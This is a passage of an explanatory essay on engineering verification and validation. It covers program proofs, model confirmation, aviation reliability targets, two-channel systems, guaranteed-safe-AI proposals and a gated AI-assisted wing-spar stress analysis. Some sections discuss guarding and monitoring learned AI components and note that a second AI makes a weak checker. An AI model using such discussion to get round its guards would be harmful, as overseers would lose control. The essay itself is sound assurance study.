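2. An algorithm is a logical structure, so axioms and definitions can describe it completely.
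3. A program running on a computer is a physical process. Only observation can establish whether the process follows the axioms.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

Fetzer concluded that program verification as a completely reliable method of guaranteeing performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The article caused an uproar, and in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, critics objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of program verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) refutes Fetzer's conclusion in a few lines in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, the proof takes one step, so verification cannot be impossible.

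Ladkin's example refutes the claim that nobody can verify any running program, but it uses a specification that every program satisfies, which is useless to an engineer. For useful specifications, Fetzer's premises seem right, and the letter does not contradict them. They matter less in practice than Fetzer suggested, because a proof changes what engineers have to test. With a proof about the test rig's software, engineers no longer have to worry about every possible operator request and can concentrate on the few physical facts that the proof assumes.

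Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made a broader argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which is neither numerical nor formal verification. They accept that mathematicians can check a numerical solution against an exact one. They deny that anyone can establish the truth of a model of a natural system:

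1. People can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where they know everything that matters.
2. Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater needs rock properties that nobody can measure everywhere, and it rests on assumptions that nobody can test separately.
3. If a model implies an observation and the observation occurs, the model may still be false, because other models can imply the same observation and errors can cancel.
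4. Therefore agreement with data can confirm a model to some degree, but cannot verify it.

The third premise applies to brackets as well. Suppose a model leaves out bending at the joint and so calculates stresses that are 10% too low. The load cell on the test rig reads 11% too high, and the engineer enters that reading into the model. The two errors nearly cancel (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1), so the model matches the measured strains. When the engineer enters the correct load for the bracket in service, the calculated stress is 10% too low.

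The second premise is weaker for a bracket than for an aquifer. Engineers choose the metal, measure the part, and can break as many copies as they can afford. They could find the faulty load cell by calibrating it against a known weight. A manufactured part is still not a closed system, because it may have hidden flaws and its users may overload it.

The usual reply to Oreskes and colleagues is that engineers need a model that is adequate for a purpose, even if it is not true. The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this view in *Model Evaluation* (2020). It replaces the claim that the model is true with a weaker one, for instance that the model's error under stated conditions is smaller than the design margin.

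The calculated stress in the bracket is 180 MPa and the permitted stress is 250 MPa, which leaves a margin of 70 MPa. Suppose tests on similar brackets show that the real stress is never more than 25 MPa above the calculated one. The real stress would then be at most 205 MPa, so the model would be adequate for the strength check even though its equations are not exactly true. The same model may be inadequate for predicting how long the bracket lasts. If the number of load cycles to failure falls with the fifth power of the stress, as it roughly does for some metal parts, a stress of 205 MPa instead of 180 MPa cuts the life by almost half.

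This is a good answer to the demand for truth, but it still requires generalising from a limited number of tests. Much depends on what counts as "similar brackets" and "stated conditions". ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) accordingly includes the number of validation points, and how the domain of intended use relates to the validation domain, among the things to consider. When the two domains barely overlap, as for the glacier in 2100, the objection by Oreskes and colleagues still largely applies.

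### Guaranteed safe AI

The same question has arisen again in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

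For a guarantee about the real world, two statements have to hold:

- Every behaviour that the world model allows satisfies the specification.
- The world model allows every behaviour that can really occur.

A verifier can prove that a computation is correct. The claim that the computation describes the real object is empirical, so the proposal depends heavily on the quality of the world model. The model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, because it can allow for a range of possibilities.

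Suppose a heater must never bring a part above 100 °C, and a controller switches it off at 90 °C with a delay of up to two minutes. If the world model lets the temperature rise by 1 to 3 °C per minute, the part reaches at most 96 °C and the proof succeeds. But if the real heater can raise the temperature by 6 °C per minute, the part can reach 102 °C despite the proof. A cautious engineer could assume 6 °C per minute in the world model from the start. The proof would then fail for this controller but succeed for one that switches off at 85 °C. A more cautious world model therefore makes the machine safer but less useful, and if the model allowed everything, no machine could be proved safe.

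*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues against the proposal. It repeats Fetzer's point that proofs are about symbols and adds practical objections. The most worrying threats, such as an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen, involve human bodies and societies. Nobody can model these in enough detail or measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Physical equipment also wears out and people tamper with it, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it to check that the proof's assumptions still hold.

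Supporters can answer that the world model need only be cautious, and that a monitor could switch the system to a safe fallback when measurements leave the range the model allows. This seems workable for a heater, where a thermometer measures the relevant quantity. It is less convincing when the model omits the cause of the failure, such as the reflections that produced false distance readings in the racing car of Ivanov and colleagues. A monitor that relied on the same sensor would have received the same false readings. Nobody has yet built a world model of damage to a whole society that comes close to meeting the second condition, so Dickson's objections look decisive there for now. For machines with few parts and well-tested physics, the proposal resembles what control engineers already do.

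### A theorem about a fluid that cannot exist

The Navier–Stokes equations are fluid engineers' best-tested world model. They treat a fluid as a continuous, viscous substance, and their most common form assumes that its density never changes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that this form of the equations can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write a version that Lean could check.

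According to the theorem, for any viscosity there is a smooth outside force that makes a fluid at rest start to swirl, and the fluid's highest speed then grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes ever thinner and faster. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a blow-up can also happen without any outside force. Their proof starts from an approximate solution found numerically and then shows rigorously that an exact one lies nearby (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). This proof also has a Lean version.

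A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, as OpenAI notes, so at some point it must stop obeying the equations. Duraiswami (2026), in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, estimates where this happens in the forced blow-up. As the vortex contracts, its speed multiplied by its radius stays nearly constant. A vortex in water that turns at 1 m/s at a radius of 1 cm therefore turns at 10 m/s at a radius of 1 mm. The pressure at its centre has then dropped by about ρu², where ρ is the density and u the speed:

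1,000 kg/m³ × (10 m/s)² = 100,000 pascals,

which is one atmosphere. At about that point the water starts to form bubbles of vapour. A more detailed calculation puts the speed at 13 to 17 m/s and the radius at 0.6 to 0.8 mm. The equations contain no boiling, so in them the pressure simply keeps falling.

The equations remain valid longer in air than in water. The vortex reaches the speed of sound, 340 m/s, at a radius of about 0.03 mm, and by then the assumption of constant density has failed. The molecular structure of air begins to matter later still, at a radius of about 0.007 mm. When the equations fail, the factor that distinguishes the blow-up from an ordinary contracting vortex has changed the speed by only 5% in water and 12% in air. An experiment would therefore show a vortex with bubbles or shock waves, and could hardly reveal whether a blow-up would have followed.

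Duraiswami describes these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they apply to the core of one solution. The unforced blow-up will have different radii. But any flow whose speed grows without limit must eventually exceed the speed of sound, so no gas can follow the constant-density equations all the way to a blow-up.

The constant-density equations allow infinite speeds, which no fluid can reach, and leave out bubbles and shock waves, which real fluids form. The first error is acceptable in a cautious proof because it only adds cases to rule out. The second is dangerous because a proof that a propeller is safe under these equations would not cover damage from collapsing vapour bubbles.

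The equations are also incomplete in ordinary turbulence. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (Eyink, 2024) explains that the molecular motion that causes viscosity must also cause small random fluctuations, which the usual equations omit. *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise* (2021) reports that these fluctuations become important just below the Kolmogorov length, the scale at which viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. That length is ν^{3/4}/ε^{1/4}, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density and ε is the power that the turbulence turns into heat per kilogram. In water with ε = 1 watt per kilogram, it is about 0.03 mm. An engineer who calculates the lift of a wing rarely resolves such small eddies, and the airfoil simulations above replaced all of them with an empirical formula.

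Few engineers expect the theorem to change their work. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a proof in either direction would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because they already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac reported similar answers from several specialists. Florian Schaefer of New York University said the equations have "a certain regime of validity", within which they describe the physics well enough.

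Engineers learned where that regime lies from wind tunnels and flight tests, and they could not have learned it from a proof about the equations. Simulations have not replaced those tests. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, told Kovac that a new aircraft can take ten years and $30 billion to develop. He estimates that roughly half of that time and money goes into building and testing physical prototypes, because the software is not good enough.

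## Can any evidence reach the failure rates that safety-critical design demands?

Engineers can use flight tests to measure how accurate a model is, but they can't afford enough tests to show that an aircraft system is as reliable as aviation rules require. The rules allow a failure that would bring down an airliner at most about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Where one in a billion comes from

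Regulators derived the figure from accident statistics. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory document, puts the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. It attributes about 10% of that risk to the aircraft's systems, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Nobody can check a design against that total until every system has been analysed, so the regulators assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which allows each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. They assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily", according to the text reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis over congested areas, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports.

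The limit is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a failure at this rate has about a 0.1 probability of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and every aircraft has many systems that could fail. They also cite a limit of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an engineer of driver-assistance systems works towards 10⁻⁸ per hour.

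### Why testing cannot show it

A system with a constant failure rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^{−λt}, so the zero-failure bound used for test brackets also applies to hours of operation. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Even the total flight time of an aircraft type over its full service life is too short. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a total of 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, or at most 1.5 billion hours.

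Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how long a system that has passed its test will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a clean test of 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of surviving another million is 0.1%. An observer with a strong prior opinion learns almost nothing from the test. In one version of their model, an observer starts out believing that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. After the same clean test, the observer raises that figure only to 1,001,000 hours.

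In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli ruled out two apparent shortcuts. One is to repair a program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued and the program processed ten inputs per second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

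The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose the actual rate is once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300. Real versions do share failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently.

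### Do these arguments apply to neural networks?

The arithmetic applies to anything engineers test as a black box. Such a test is valid only if its cases resemble those in service and the tester knows the right answer to each one. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives one input per month in service and can be tested at 0.1 seconds per input, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the target. A surrogate model is similar in that it answers in milliseconds and engineers use it only occasionally. But if a finite-element program needs ten minutes to produce each right answer, the three billion answers needed for the test would take 57,000 years of computing.

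One of Littlewood and Strigini's premises applies fully only to conventional software. A mechanical engineer who tests a bar at 20 kilonewtons (kN) can conclude that it will hold 10 kN, but programs offer no such margin because they fail on particular combinations of inputs, not under some general stress. Neural networks also lack this margin, since no test input is "heavier" than all the others. However, a ReLU network is continuous, so a verifier can bound how fast its output changes. If the true stress also changes slowly around a test point, a correct answer there covers the nearby points too. Like other worst-case proofs, this is realistic over a whole design range only for networks with few inputs.

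Learned models are harder to assess than conventional software in two respects. A programmer who fixes a bug may change a few lines and can argue that the rest works as before, but retraining can change every weight in a network, so earlier test hours may no longer count. Engineers also have little insight into how a trained network works. Besides testing, aircraft manufacturers examine the design and its construction in detail, and their safety record supports this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding this requires infeasible for most learned components.

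### Combining tests with prior evidence

Suppose such an examination leaves an engineer 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, its failure rate λ is unknown, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes whichever λ leads to the worst conclusion. After n hours of testing without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next m hours is at most the largest value, over all λ, of

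0.05 e^{−λn}(1 − e^{−λm}) / (0.95 + 0.05 e^{−λn}).

A high λ would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a low one adds little risk afterwards, so the worst case lies in between. For m = 10n the maximum failure probability is 3.6%. The system therefore has at least a 96% chance of running without failure for ten times as long as the test, compared with 9% for the observer without a prior opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby use this factor of ten as a rule of thumb. Most of the 96% comes from the engineer's initial confidence, not from the test. The engineer still needs about 19 million hours of testing to bring the failure probability in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹.

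Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by "bootstrapping". A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start with, and each year of service without a failure adds evidence for the next. Responding to criticism by Philip Koopman, they acknowledge that early users bear more risk but consider this acceptable. With 95% initial confidence, the risk looks too high for a catastrophic failure. The worst case is a 3.6% chance of failure in the first year, an average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 360 times the aviation limit. To meet the limit in that year, the engineer would need an initial confidence of about 99.986%.

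Even 95% confidence that a learned component has no faults is hard to justify. A network that gave dangerously wrong answers in 0.1% of its tests certainly has faults, so the assessment method has no such confidence to start from. A small network with a worst-case proof is an exception. A good record with the same training method helps only a little. If a training method has succeeded in all n previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again, which is 92% after ten successes.

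### Simulating rare failures

Engineers can sometimes calculate the probability of a rare failure instead of waiting for one. Suppose variations in load give the bracket's peak stress a normal distribution with a mean of 180 MPa and a standard deviation of 14 MPa. The limit of 250 MPa is five standard deviations above the mean, so the stress exceeds it with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer who simulates random loads needs about 350 million runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10%.

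Importance sampling needs about 570 runs. The engineer draws loads from a distribution centred on the load that produces 250 MPa, so about half of the runs exceed the limit. Each run that exceeds it gets a weight equal to the load's probability density in service divided by its density in the sampling distribution. The other runs get a weight of zero. The average weight over all runs is the estimated failure probability.

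If 570 finite-element runs are still too slow, the engineer might train a surrogate on results already available for 1,000 random loads and sample that instead. Suppose, though, that a gap opens in the real bracket's bolted joint at 222 MPa, and the stress then rises twice as fast with the load. Only about one random load in 740 produces that much stress, so the training data include one or two examples, or none, and the surrogate fits a straight line. A million importance samples from the surrogate give a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 0.24%. The true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 110 times higher. The standard error measures only sampling error, so taking more samples reduces it without correcting the surrogate's error.

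If the finite-element program models the gap, the engineer can find the mistake by running it on some of the sampled loads. Where the surrogate predicts 240 MPa, the program gives 258 MPa. About 700 of these runs, correctly weighted, would estimate the true probability with a standard error of 10%. This works because sampling with the surrogate still produced the right loads. With dozens of inputs, brackets may also fail where the surrogate predicts low stress, and the engineer would rarely sample there.

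Even a perfect simulation depends on the assumed distribution of loads, and few engineers have measured loads that occur once in several million cases. If the standard deviation were 15.4 MPa instead of 14, the straight-line model would give a failure probability almost ten times as high.

### A channel that may be perfect

Engineers can also combine two systems, each with a failure probability that evidence can realistically support. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code and may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an event that calls for a shutdown. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor, so an accident requires both to fail on the same demand.

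Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels gives the wrong probability that both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million that multiplication gives.

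Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the simple channel by a different number. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
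2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and does not vary from demand to demand. For someone who knows p, it therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this one.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p × q.

With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷. About 3,000 random demands without a failure can support this p at 95% confidence. Formal verification can support q, but a correct proof does not guarantee that the channel is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such a probability.

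The multiplication also assumes that p and q are known, whereas assessors only have beliefs about them. If both design teams misread the same requirement, both numbers are too low at once. Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability C for such shared mistakes and assume that both channels then fail for certain. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q now stand for the assessors' average estimates when there is no shared mistake. They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. The total is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the product, and improving either channel would hardly reduce it.

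Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a rule that needs no C, in which the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p is below 10⁻³ and 90% sure that q is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. The rule doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be in the remaining 15%.

These are probabilities per demand. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per demand is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the aviation target. The hourly rate is not reduced in this way for a flight controller that has to act ten times a second.

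### Putting a guard around a learned component

The simple channel can watch for danger and intervene without doing the complex channel's job. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the rest of the system has to compensate, for example through a strongly assured guard that checks the component's behaviour as it runs. The paper recommends such a guard where checking a result is easier than producing it. A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), urges engineers to concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe.

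One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays in a given block of airspace. A learned controller can fly it while a conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The developers of those two systems don't need to know how the learned controller works.

On the test rig, the guard could be a separate load cell that opens a pressure-release valve. It would catch the actuator that reads newtons as pounds-force, which no proof about the control software could catch. The guard also has to act in time. If the force can rise by 20 kN per second and the valve takes 0.05 seconds to open, the guard has to trip at 9 kN to keep the force below 10 kN.

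A guard should measure the danger itself, not whether each component meets its own requirements. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the flight warning computer was programmed to ignore that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

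Guards are hardest to build where recognising the danger itself requires AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software kept reclassifying her, with labels including "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem. Simple automatic braking avoids some of that difficulty, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest that designers sometimes change the task instead, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

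A second AI system is a weaker safeguard than a conventional guard. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted one AI system to write the code and another to write its guardrails, much as companies separate developers from testers. This probably helps, but language models share many errors, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail together.

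The main objection to guards is that they need a specification, which may not exist. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards depend on well-defined safety requirements. They also attribute all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in setting and validating such requirements, and none to software that failed to meet them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the consequences of a single faulty sensor.

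Even a perfect guard catches only the failures its specification covers, so small gaps in the specification limit how reliable the system can be. Suppose a learned component fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000, and the guard's specification covers 99% of those failures. The system then fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per demand. Reaching 10⁻⁷ requires a specification that covers 99.99%. To show this coverage by testing at 95% confidence, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 random dangerous failures, with the guard catching every one. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that takes 30 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can save time by injecting faults, but this tests the guard only against faults that somebody has thought of.

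The objection is weaker for machines whose dangerous states can be described briefly. A reactor protection system checks a few flows, temperatures, pressures and measures of nuclear activity, and doesn't need a detailed model of the core. The objection is stronger for a self-driving car in a city, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

A bracket usually has no safeguard in service, so its design has to be checked before manufacture. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) extends the idea of compensating for weakly assured components to the individual steps of a design process. Tan allows an AI-generated geometry into the stress analysis only after a conventional program has checked it.

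## What did one complete AI-assisted structural analysis establish?

Tan applied this rule in a complete analysis of a segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The segment is tapered aluminium, 2.4 metres long, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. It has two flanges 18 mm thick, an 8 mm web with four holes between them, and three stiffeners that brace the web. The analysis established that the AI-generated geometry matched its specification to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and that the calculated resistance to buckling met the project's limit. Every calculated stress was well below the allowable value, but the analysis did not establish that the spar is strong enough.

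### Six ways to divide the work

Tan splits the analysis into units of work small enough for a single kind of check to suit the whole unit. For each one, the engineer chooses one of six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Units in the spar study |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program (a deterministic gate) checks the AI's output | Every admitted output satisfies the specification, if the gate is sound | 1 |
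| A statistically calibrated gate checks the AI's output | At a stated confidence, few admitted outputs violate the specification and the gate admits a minimum share | 0 |
| AI drafts, a person accepts or rejects | A named person has accepted every released draft | 4 |
| AI advises, a person produces the result | A named person made the decision, and the records label AI material as advice | 6 |
| An established conventional tool does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's result | 6 |
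| People work without AI | No AI output contributes | 0 |

The engineer chooses by answering questions in a fixed order. If an established program already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the engineer keeps the program. If AI can't contribute, or the rules forbid it, people do the work without it. If AI can help but its output must not become the result, the engineer uses it only for advice. If AI output may become the result, the engineer uses a deterministic gate that has evidence of soundness, or a calibrated gate if there is no such deterministic gate. If neither is available, even if one could be written, a person has to accept each draft.

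Tan also applied the scheme to the records of an earlier analysis of the same spar, from April 2026. Those records described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but on the surviving evidence these checks were human judgements that nobody had properly recorded. None of the 22 items Tan examined had complete evidence for its arrangement.

The guarantees concern different things, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. A deterministic gate can make it certain that every hole has a radius of 60 mm. A calibrated gate might show that at most 1% of admitted designs are unfit for use. The first guarantee is more certain but covers much less. A signature guarantees that an identified person took responsibility, but it provides no error rate.

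The two gates can be compared only if they use the same specification. In that case, a sound deterministic gate admits no violations, so it meets any limit on the error rate. But it may reject almost everything, and so admit less than the minimum share that a calibrated gate guarantees.

For the same reason, Tan does not combine the 17 guarantees into a score for the whole analysis. A program can also correctly compare stresses with limits when the stresses themselves are wrong.

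### The geometry and its gate

Claude Opus 5.5 took 40 seconds to write a program that generates the spar's geometry. It had no access to the gate's code, an existing reference program or any later result. The gate ran the program, loaded the exported geometry in a fresh process and made 23 checks, including hole positions, flange outlines and face areas. The geometry passed them all on the first attempt. If it had failed, the AI could have tried twice more, with a list of the failed checks. If those attempts had also failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same gate.

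The value of this result depends on the gate. Tan had tested it on 32 cases, 25 of which had an expected outcome, and the gate produced that outcome in all 25. Fifteen cases contained deliberate errors in the geometry, such as a hole 1 mm out of place or a stiffener on the wrong side of the web. In one, the program printed the correct overall dimensions but had moved a hole. The gate measures the geometry itself, so it rejected that case. These tests are good evidence that the gate is sound, but they don't prove it.

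The gate also can't test whether the dimensions are sensible. An AI had suggested the original values, Tan had adopted them, and the gate checked only that the program reproduced them. If the holes were too large for the load, the geometry would still pass all 23 checks.

A single success is very little evidence of the AI's reliability. By the zero-failure formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

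### A low stress that did not pass

After the gate, only conventional programs handled the calculation. They divided the spar into meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements, wrote and checked 21 input files, and ran the solver CalculiX. Tan had fixed the criteria and tolerances beforehand and recorded a digital fingerprint of 61 files, so any later change would be visible.

The stress criterion has two parts. Each stress must stay below the yield strength of the metal, and it must have settled, which means that the change from the medium mesh to the fine one is at most 5% of the fine-mesh value. For deflection and buckling, the tolerance is 1%. These are the results for positive load, with deflection and stresses at the highest load analysed:

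| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection of the tip | 31.351 mm | 31.354 mm | 0.01% | 1% |
| Smallest buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% |
| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% |

The fine-mesh flange stress of 246.5 MPa is only 53% of the allowable 469 MPa, but it is 64 MPa (35%) higher than the medium-mesh value. Because the stress was still rising as the mesh was refined, the analysis did not establish an upper limit for it. If each further refinement added another 64 MPa, the fourth would take the stress above the allowable value.

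In the equations of linear elasticity, the stress at a sharp, rigidly held corner can be infinite, in which case the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined. Tan does not establish whether that happened here. Real metal would yield slightly at such a corner, so a high calculated peak would not necessarily mean that the spar breaks. The evaluation program still did not mark any of the four stress criteria, which cover two load levels in each direction, as passed.

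Tan had expected trouble at the clamped end. At the corner where the flange meets the clamp, the calculated stress rose from 255 to 299 to 340 MPa as the mesh became finer. The approved rule called for reporting this peak separately and excluded the first 0.2 metres of the flange from the criterion. In the run, however, the highest remaining stress appeared at the opposite end, at the corner where a rigid link applies the load, which the rule did not exclude. An AI had helped draft the rule, a person had approved it, and a program applied it correctly, but the specification still fell short of the requirement because it did not cover this case.

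Afterwards, Tan recalculated the flange stress without the last 0.2 metres at either end. It changed by only 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, and was close to the 171 MPa that simple beam theory gives at the clamped end. The flange is therefore probably well within the limit away from its ends. Tan still left the verdict unchanged and would apply a new rule only to a new run, because an engineer who redraws the boundary after seeing the results can often find a region that passes. A new flange rule would not have been enough anyway, because the stiffener stress had not settled either. It changed by 13% even without the metal nearest the flanges.

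The unresolved criteria were left for Tan to judge. Tan kept the design, did not run a finer mesh and recorded the stresses as unresolved, so the study does not establish whether the spar is strong enough.

The spar did meet the buckling criteria. A buckling factor is the multiple of the applied load at which the structure suddenly gives way sideways. The smallest factors were 4.835 for positive load and 12.086 for negative load, against a required 1.5, and both had settled to within about 0.1%. These factors assume a perfectly shaped spar. They also depend on how the model holds the tip and the sides, because the whole spar moves sideways and twists in the first form of buckling.

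Tan also repeated the highest load case with equations that allow for large movements. Deflection and stresses agreed with the first calculation to within 2%, but Tan had decided in advance not to accept this comparison automatically, because the link that applies the load might be accurate only for small rotations. The moments in the second calculation were out of balance by 0.020%, twice the permitted amount. The tip had rotated by θ = 0.0202 radians, and a link accurate only for small rotations should cause an error of about θ²/2, which is also 0.020%.

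### When is a gated AI better than the existing process?

Even a sound gate doesn't guarantee that the AI route beats the process it replaces. Tan derives a formula for comparing the two over many similar jobs:

gain ≥ P(admitted) × (q − η − γ)

The gain is the increase in the probability that the final result meets the requirement, and P(admitted) is the share of AI outputs that the gate admits. The old process's error rate on those same jobs is q. Among the admitted outputs, η is the share that violate the specification, and γ is the share that satisfy the specification but not the requirement.

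When the gate rejects an output, the job goes to a fallback, such as an engineer. Tan assumes that the fallback succeeds on these jobs as often as the old process would have, so the rejected jobs cancel out of the comparison. On the admitted jobs, the old process would have succeeded with probability 1 − q. The AI succeeds with probability at least 1 − η − γ, because each of its failures either violates the specification or satisfies it while missing the requirement. Subtracting the old process's probability from the AI's and multiplying by the admitted share gives the formula. It is a lower bound because an output that violates the specification may still meet the requirement. A sound gate admits no outputs that violate the specification, so η is zero and the formula is exact.

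Suppose a company designs 1,000 brackets a year. A sound gate admits 80% of the AI's designs, and 2% of the admitted designs miss something that the specification left out. If engineers get 5% of brackets wrong, whether or not the gate would admit the AI's design, the gain is

0.8 × (0.05 − 0 − 0.02) = 0.024,

or 24 more good brackets a year.

Now suppose that the gate admits mainly easy brackets. Engineers get only 1% of those wrong and 21% of the others, which is still 5% overall. The gain becomes

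0.8 × (0.01 − 0 − 0.02) = −0.008,

so the company ends up with eight fewer good brackets. Anyone who put the overall error rate of 5% into the formula would have expected 24 more.

The gain also depends on the assumption about the fallback. If engineers who have seen a rejected AI design make errors on an extra 5% of the 200 rejected jobs, the company gets ten fewer good brackets, and the gain in the first example falls from 24 to 14.

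The hardest number to obtain is γ, because someone has to judge the designs against the requirement itself. If γ were zero, a sound gate could never make the results worse, no matter how unreliable the AI was. But approving a specification does not make γ zero, as the flange rule shows.

Tan does not apply the formula to the spar because the formula requires a population of similar jobs. The study covers only one job and has no record of how often engineers get such spars wrong.

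### One run and one judge

Tan ran the analysis once, approved the criteria, reviewed the gate's code and made all the engineering judgements. AI had compiled the evidence and proposed findings for several of those judgements. Tan cites research in which both experts and novices relied too heavily on automated advice, and training alone did not prevent it. Nobody has checked whether an independent engineer would reach the same conclusions.

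Tan reports no test on a real spar, so the stresses and buckling factors describe a simplified model. Tan therefore does not claim structural safety, certification or time savings.

### A flow analysis with a reference to compare

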